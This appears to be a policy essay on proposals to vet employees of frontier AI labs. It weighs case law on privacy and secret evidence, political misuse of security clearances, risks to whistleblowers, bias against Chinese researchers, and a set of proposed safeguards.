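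Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, assumed without deciding that the Constitution protects some right to keep personal information private. He concluded that the checks did not violate it because the government was acting as "proprietor" of its own laboratory, where it has much more freedom than when it regulates the public, and because the Privacy Act limited what the government could do with the answers. He added that the government had to show only that its questions were reasonable, not that they were necessary.

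A frontier lab is not the government's property, so Alito's first reason would not apply, and the engineer would have a better case than the NASA scientists did. She would probably still lose if privacy were her only argument. Alito relied on *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), in which the Court let New York keep a list of everyone prescribed certain dangerous drugs. New York was regulating the public, but it still won, largely because its law kept the list confidential.

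Supporters of vetting can add that employers already ask about much of this. According to a figure Alito cited, more than 88 per cent of US companies run background checks. That supports a check at hiring more than it supports years of automated searches, which the Court did not consider.

EPIC, which recounts the case in *NASA v. Nelson*, filed a brief for the scientists. It worried, among other things, that hackers might steal the files, and hackers did steal similar files from the Office of Personnel Management a few years later. That breach is the best practical argument against collecting more than an agency needs. Congress should weigh it, since the courts seem unlikely to act on it.

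### Secret accusations

The law is more favourable to lab staff when the government bars them from private-sector work on evidence it will not show them. During the Korean War, the Coast Guard began screening merchant seamen, who worked for private shipping companies. It eventually screened more than 800,000 seamen and dockworkers and refused or revoked the papers of several thousand. A seaman who failed could appeal to a board with members from the Coast Guard, management and labour, but he had to prove himself trustworthy without knowing who had accused him, or much more than the general category of the charge. The board could only make a recommendation to the head of the Coast Guard, who had made the original decision to refuse him.

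A district judge ordered the Coast Guard to give more detail but let it withhold anything that might identify an informer. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that this was not enough. They imagined a seaman accused of insulting the American flag in conversation with an acquaintance. The Coast Guard could not mention the conversation without exposing the acquaintance, so the seaman would never discover that his accuser was a bitter rival for a union post.

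The judges in *Parker* did not object to screening itself, and they left open whether better rules might limit the right to question informers. The case may be the most useful precedent for lab staff because the seamen were private workers on private ships, and the court thought their right to follow their occupation deserved more protection than a government job. The court's rulings also bind federal trial courts in California.

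William Greene's case shows how secret evidence can damage an engineer's career. He was general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy Secretary withdrew his access to classified information because of alleged communist sympathies, and the company had to let him go. Greene said the friends and publications that had raised suspicion were his former wife's. At his hearing the government called no witnesses, and board members relied on confidential reports that he never saw. They asked one of his witnesses whether the former wife wore shoes and stockings when she received guests. Greene's pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 when he ended up working as an architectural draftsman.

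Greene won in the U.S. Supreme Court on narrow grounds. *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) held that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised a programme under which people could lose their careers without being able to confront their accusers. The Court did not decide whether such a programme would be constitutional if they had authorised it. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gives contractors' employees a written statement of reasons and a hearing, with exceptions for secret sources.

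Two years after *Greene*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Rachel Brawner, a cook whom the Navy had barred from a weapons factory without a hearing. She had lost access to only one military site and could still cook elsewhere. An engineer whom one lab moves to a job without access to its model weights is in a somewhat similar position, but if every frontier lab consults the same agency and turns her away, her position is much closer to Greene's.

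A voluntary scheme might avoid these cases. The Constitution restrains the government, and an agency that only makes a recommendation can say that the lab made the decision. The engineer would have to show that the lab had no real choice. *Egan* would be less of an obstacle to her claim, because her vetting result would not be a clearance decision.

The standard defence of secret evidence is that informers will stop talking if their names might come out. The FBI made this argument in the seamen's case, and the appeal judges accepted that some information would be lost but thought the loss acceptable. The argument is stronger when the source is an intercepted message or an agent inside a foreign intelligence service, since exposure could end the operation or get someone killed. Even then, an agency can usually tell the engineer what it suspects her of without revealing the source.

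### Could the vetting spread to other workers?

The judges in *Parker* also warned that if the Coast Guard could treat seamen this way, Congress could do the same to train crews, track inspectors and factory packers, who had just as many chances to commit sabotage.

Vetting has already spread. Continuous vetting began with national security jobs and then expanded to public-trust positions. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* describes plans to extend it to low-risk government jobs during the 2027 fiscal year. Graham (2026) reported in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the Transportation Department is using AI to look for links between applicants for research grants and potential adversaries. Unlike most lab engineers, those applicants are asking for public money.

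A scheme limited to people who can copy frontier weights would cover a few thousand people at most, and Congress could write that limit into the statute. But if models as capable as today's best become cheap to train, there would be pressure to widen the scheme, because the same reasoning would apply to staff at hundreds of companies and perhaps at university laboratories.

### Political pressure

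In April 2025 President Trump showed how an official can use clearances against a company. Chris Krebs, who led CISA during the 2020 election, had refused to endorse Trump's false claim that it was stolen. He later joined SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. In the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump accused Krebs of censoring conservative views and ordered agencies to revoke his clearance. He also ordered them to suspend the clearances of "individuals at entities associated with Krebs", including SentinelOne. He accused none of SentinelOne's other employees of anything and set no deadline for the review that would decide whether to restore their clearances.

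SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees held clearances and that it would cooperate with the review, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* (2025). A week after the order, Krebs resigned to fight the administration. According to The Record, he told colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's". Other security companies mostly kept quiet, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025).

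A frontier lab would be far more exposed than SentinelOne, which could carry on without ten clearances. If a lab's engineers needed government approval to access the model weights, an official could halt its main work within hours by suspending the approvals. The administration has already been in open conflict with Anthropic. Having this power would give an official influence even if they never used it.

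The June letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that the government already has blunt ways to apply pressure, so vetting would add to its leverage without creating it. Courts can also intervene, as four federal trial judges did in 2025 when they struck down Trump's orders against law firms, which included action against the lawyers' clearances. Congress could write a vetting law that lists the permitted grounds and requires a finding about each individual. An order like the one against SentinelOne would plainly violate such a law.

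Clearances lack that protection, so a scheme built on them would lack it too. Companies also do not always know how clearance decisions affect them. In March 2026, an industry representative complained to NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on industrial security, that companies had received no formal guidance on orders removing clearances from former senior intelligence officials on their boards. The orders dated back to January 2025.

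### Would vetted staff still speak out?

Much of what the public knows about safety problems inside labs comes from people who worked there. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk. Six withheld their names. They were worried about their employers, and vetting would give them reason to worry about a federal agency too.

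An engineer who sees nothing classified could fail her next security review for giving a journalist an internal memo about a dangerous model, even if the memo was accurate and the public needed to see it. Passing the check would not impose a duty of secrecy on her, but she would have to keep meeting the criteria for approval. The government's standard guidelines list the mishandling of protected information as a security concern, and they count a company's proprietary information as protected.

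California's 2025 law on frontier AI would give a whistleblower only limited protection. It forbids large labs to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It does not cover a warning to the press, and a state law cannot easily restrain a federal agency.

Criticising the government might be harder still. Suppose a cryptographer believes that the NSA is keeping quiet about a weakness in encryption that hospitals still use. If the government has classified the weakness, she faces prosecution for disclosing it, whether or not anyone vets her. If it hasn't, the law may well protect her, but the NSA could be giving information to the people who decide whether she keeps her access. If she stayed silent for fear of losing it, the constitutional limits on stopping research would not help her much.

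It is hard to say how often this would happen. Companies with government business stayed silent after the SentinelOne order to avoid a fight, but that is weak evidence of what individual engineers would do. Many people with clearances do criticise the government, including Krebs, though he lost his clearance and left his job. Vetting could also help some whistleblowers, because an engineer whose lab ignores a security hole would know of an agency that has a reason to listen.

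### Bias against Chinese researchers

The Justice Department's China Initiative is the best recent evidence of how a hunt for foreign agents can go wrong. It began in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Over time, prosecutors brought more cases against academics for failing to declare Chinese jobs or grants, often without alleging that they had stolen anything. MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged by late 2021. Nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter.

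Neither the high share of Chinese defendants in the Justice Department's China Initiative nor its low conviction rate proves bias by itself. China's intelligence services often recruit people with family in China, so an unbiased investigation could also produce mostly Chinese defendants. Some of those charged were hackers in China whom no American court could try, which lowers the conviction rate. When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, the official in charge said he had found no sign of prejudice in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception of prejudice.

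Two of the failed cases are directly relevant to vetting. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of hiding Chinese ties in a grant application. They dropped the case after the Energy Department told them he had not been required to disclose those ties. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial on charges of concealing a part-time post in Beijing. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had falsely linked Hu to the Chinese military in a briefing to the university. A judge acquitted Hu in 2021, but the university had already dismissed him and reinstated him only later.

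Vetting also relies on forms that ask about foreign ties and on officials who privately tell an employer what they suspect. Investigators misread what a form required in Chen's case, and Hu's employer readily believed what an agency told it. Both men were cleared because prosecutors had to bring a case in public. An engineer who loses access because of a confidential recommendation gets no trial, and discrimination laws are of limited use to her if she can't see the evidence.

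The damage went well beyond the people charged. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who were already worried may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. But even if far fewer than 61 per cent left, their departure could hurt American labs more than a few thefts would.

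Defenders of vetting can fairly say that its consequences are milder than prosecution. An engineer might be moved to another project for a month while someone checks a fact, rather than arrested. Asking everyone clear questions might also protect Chinese staff better than the present mixture of rumour and private suspicion.

### Safeguards

Each objection suggests a rule that Congress or an agency could adopt before vetting begins.

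| Safeguard | What it would require | Objection it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the engineer which records the agency will search, and tell her of any alert that may affect her access | Privacy |
| Reasons | Put the suspicion in writing, leaving out only what would expose a source | Secret accusations |
| Independent appeal | Let someone outside the agency read the whole file and overrule it | Secret accusations and political pressure |
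| Individual findings | Forbid suspensions of a whole company or team | Political pressure |
| Limits on data use | Keep vetting files away from immigration officers and from officials who award contracts | Privacy and bias |
| Expiry dates | Stop the searches when she leaves the sensitive role, and delete old alerts | Privacy and the spread of vetting |
| Whistleblower protection | Forbid the agency to count a lawful warning against her | Speech |

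The appeal is probably the most important of these, because without it nobody outside the agency could tell whether the other rules were being followed. The secret part of the file makes an appeal difficult. In some national security cases, Britain appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected but generally cannot discuss it with them. This is much worse than being able to answer the accusation oneself, but much better than having nobody to test it. The engineer should keep her pay in the meantime, and the agency should face a deadline, given how quickly unresolved alerts have built up at DCSA.

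Whistleblower protection should cover an engineer who sends a regulator a test result that her lab has concealed, but not one who publishes a model's weights and calls it a warning. For cases in between, Congress could borrow from existing whistleblower law. If the agency restricted someone soon after she raised a concern, it would have to prove that it would have restricted her anyway.

Expiry dates on alerts, however, could cause an agency to miss a recruitment attempt that no single alert would reveal. Three clumsy approaches by the same foreign company over six years might be one example. A reasonable compromise would be to delete alerts within a year if staff have dismissed them as mistaken or trivial, and to keep the rest until the employee leaves. The searches could stop within 45 days of that departure, as they do now for contractors' employees.

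Each of these rules deals with one person at a time, so none would reveal a pattern of bias. To show whether there was one, the agency would have to publish how many people it had flagged, restricted and cleared on appeal, by country of birth. It would need to combine the figures for all labs, because the numbers at any one lab would be small enough for colleagues to guess who had failed.
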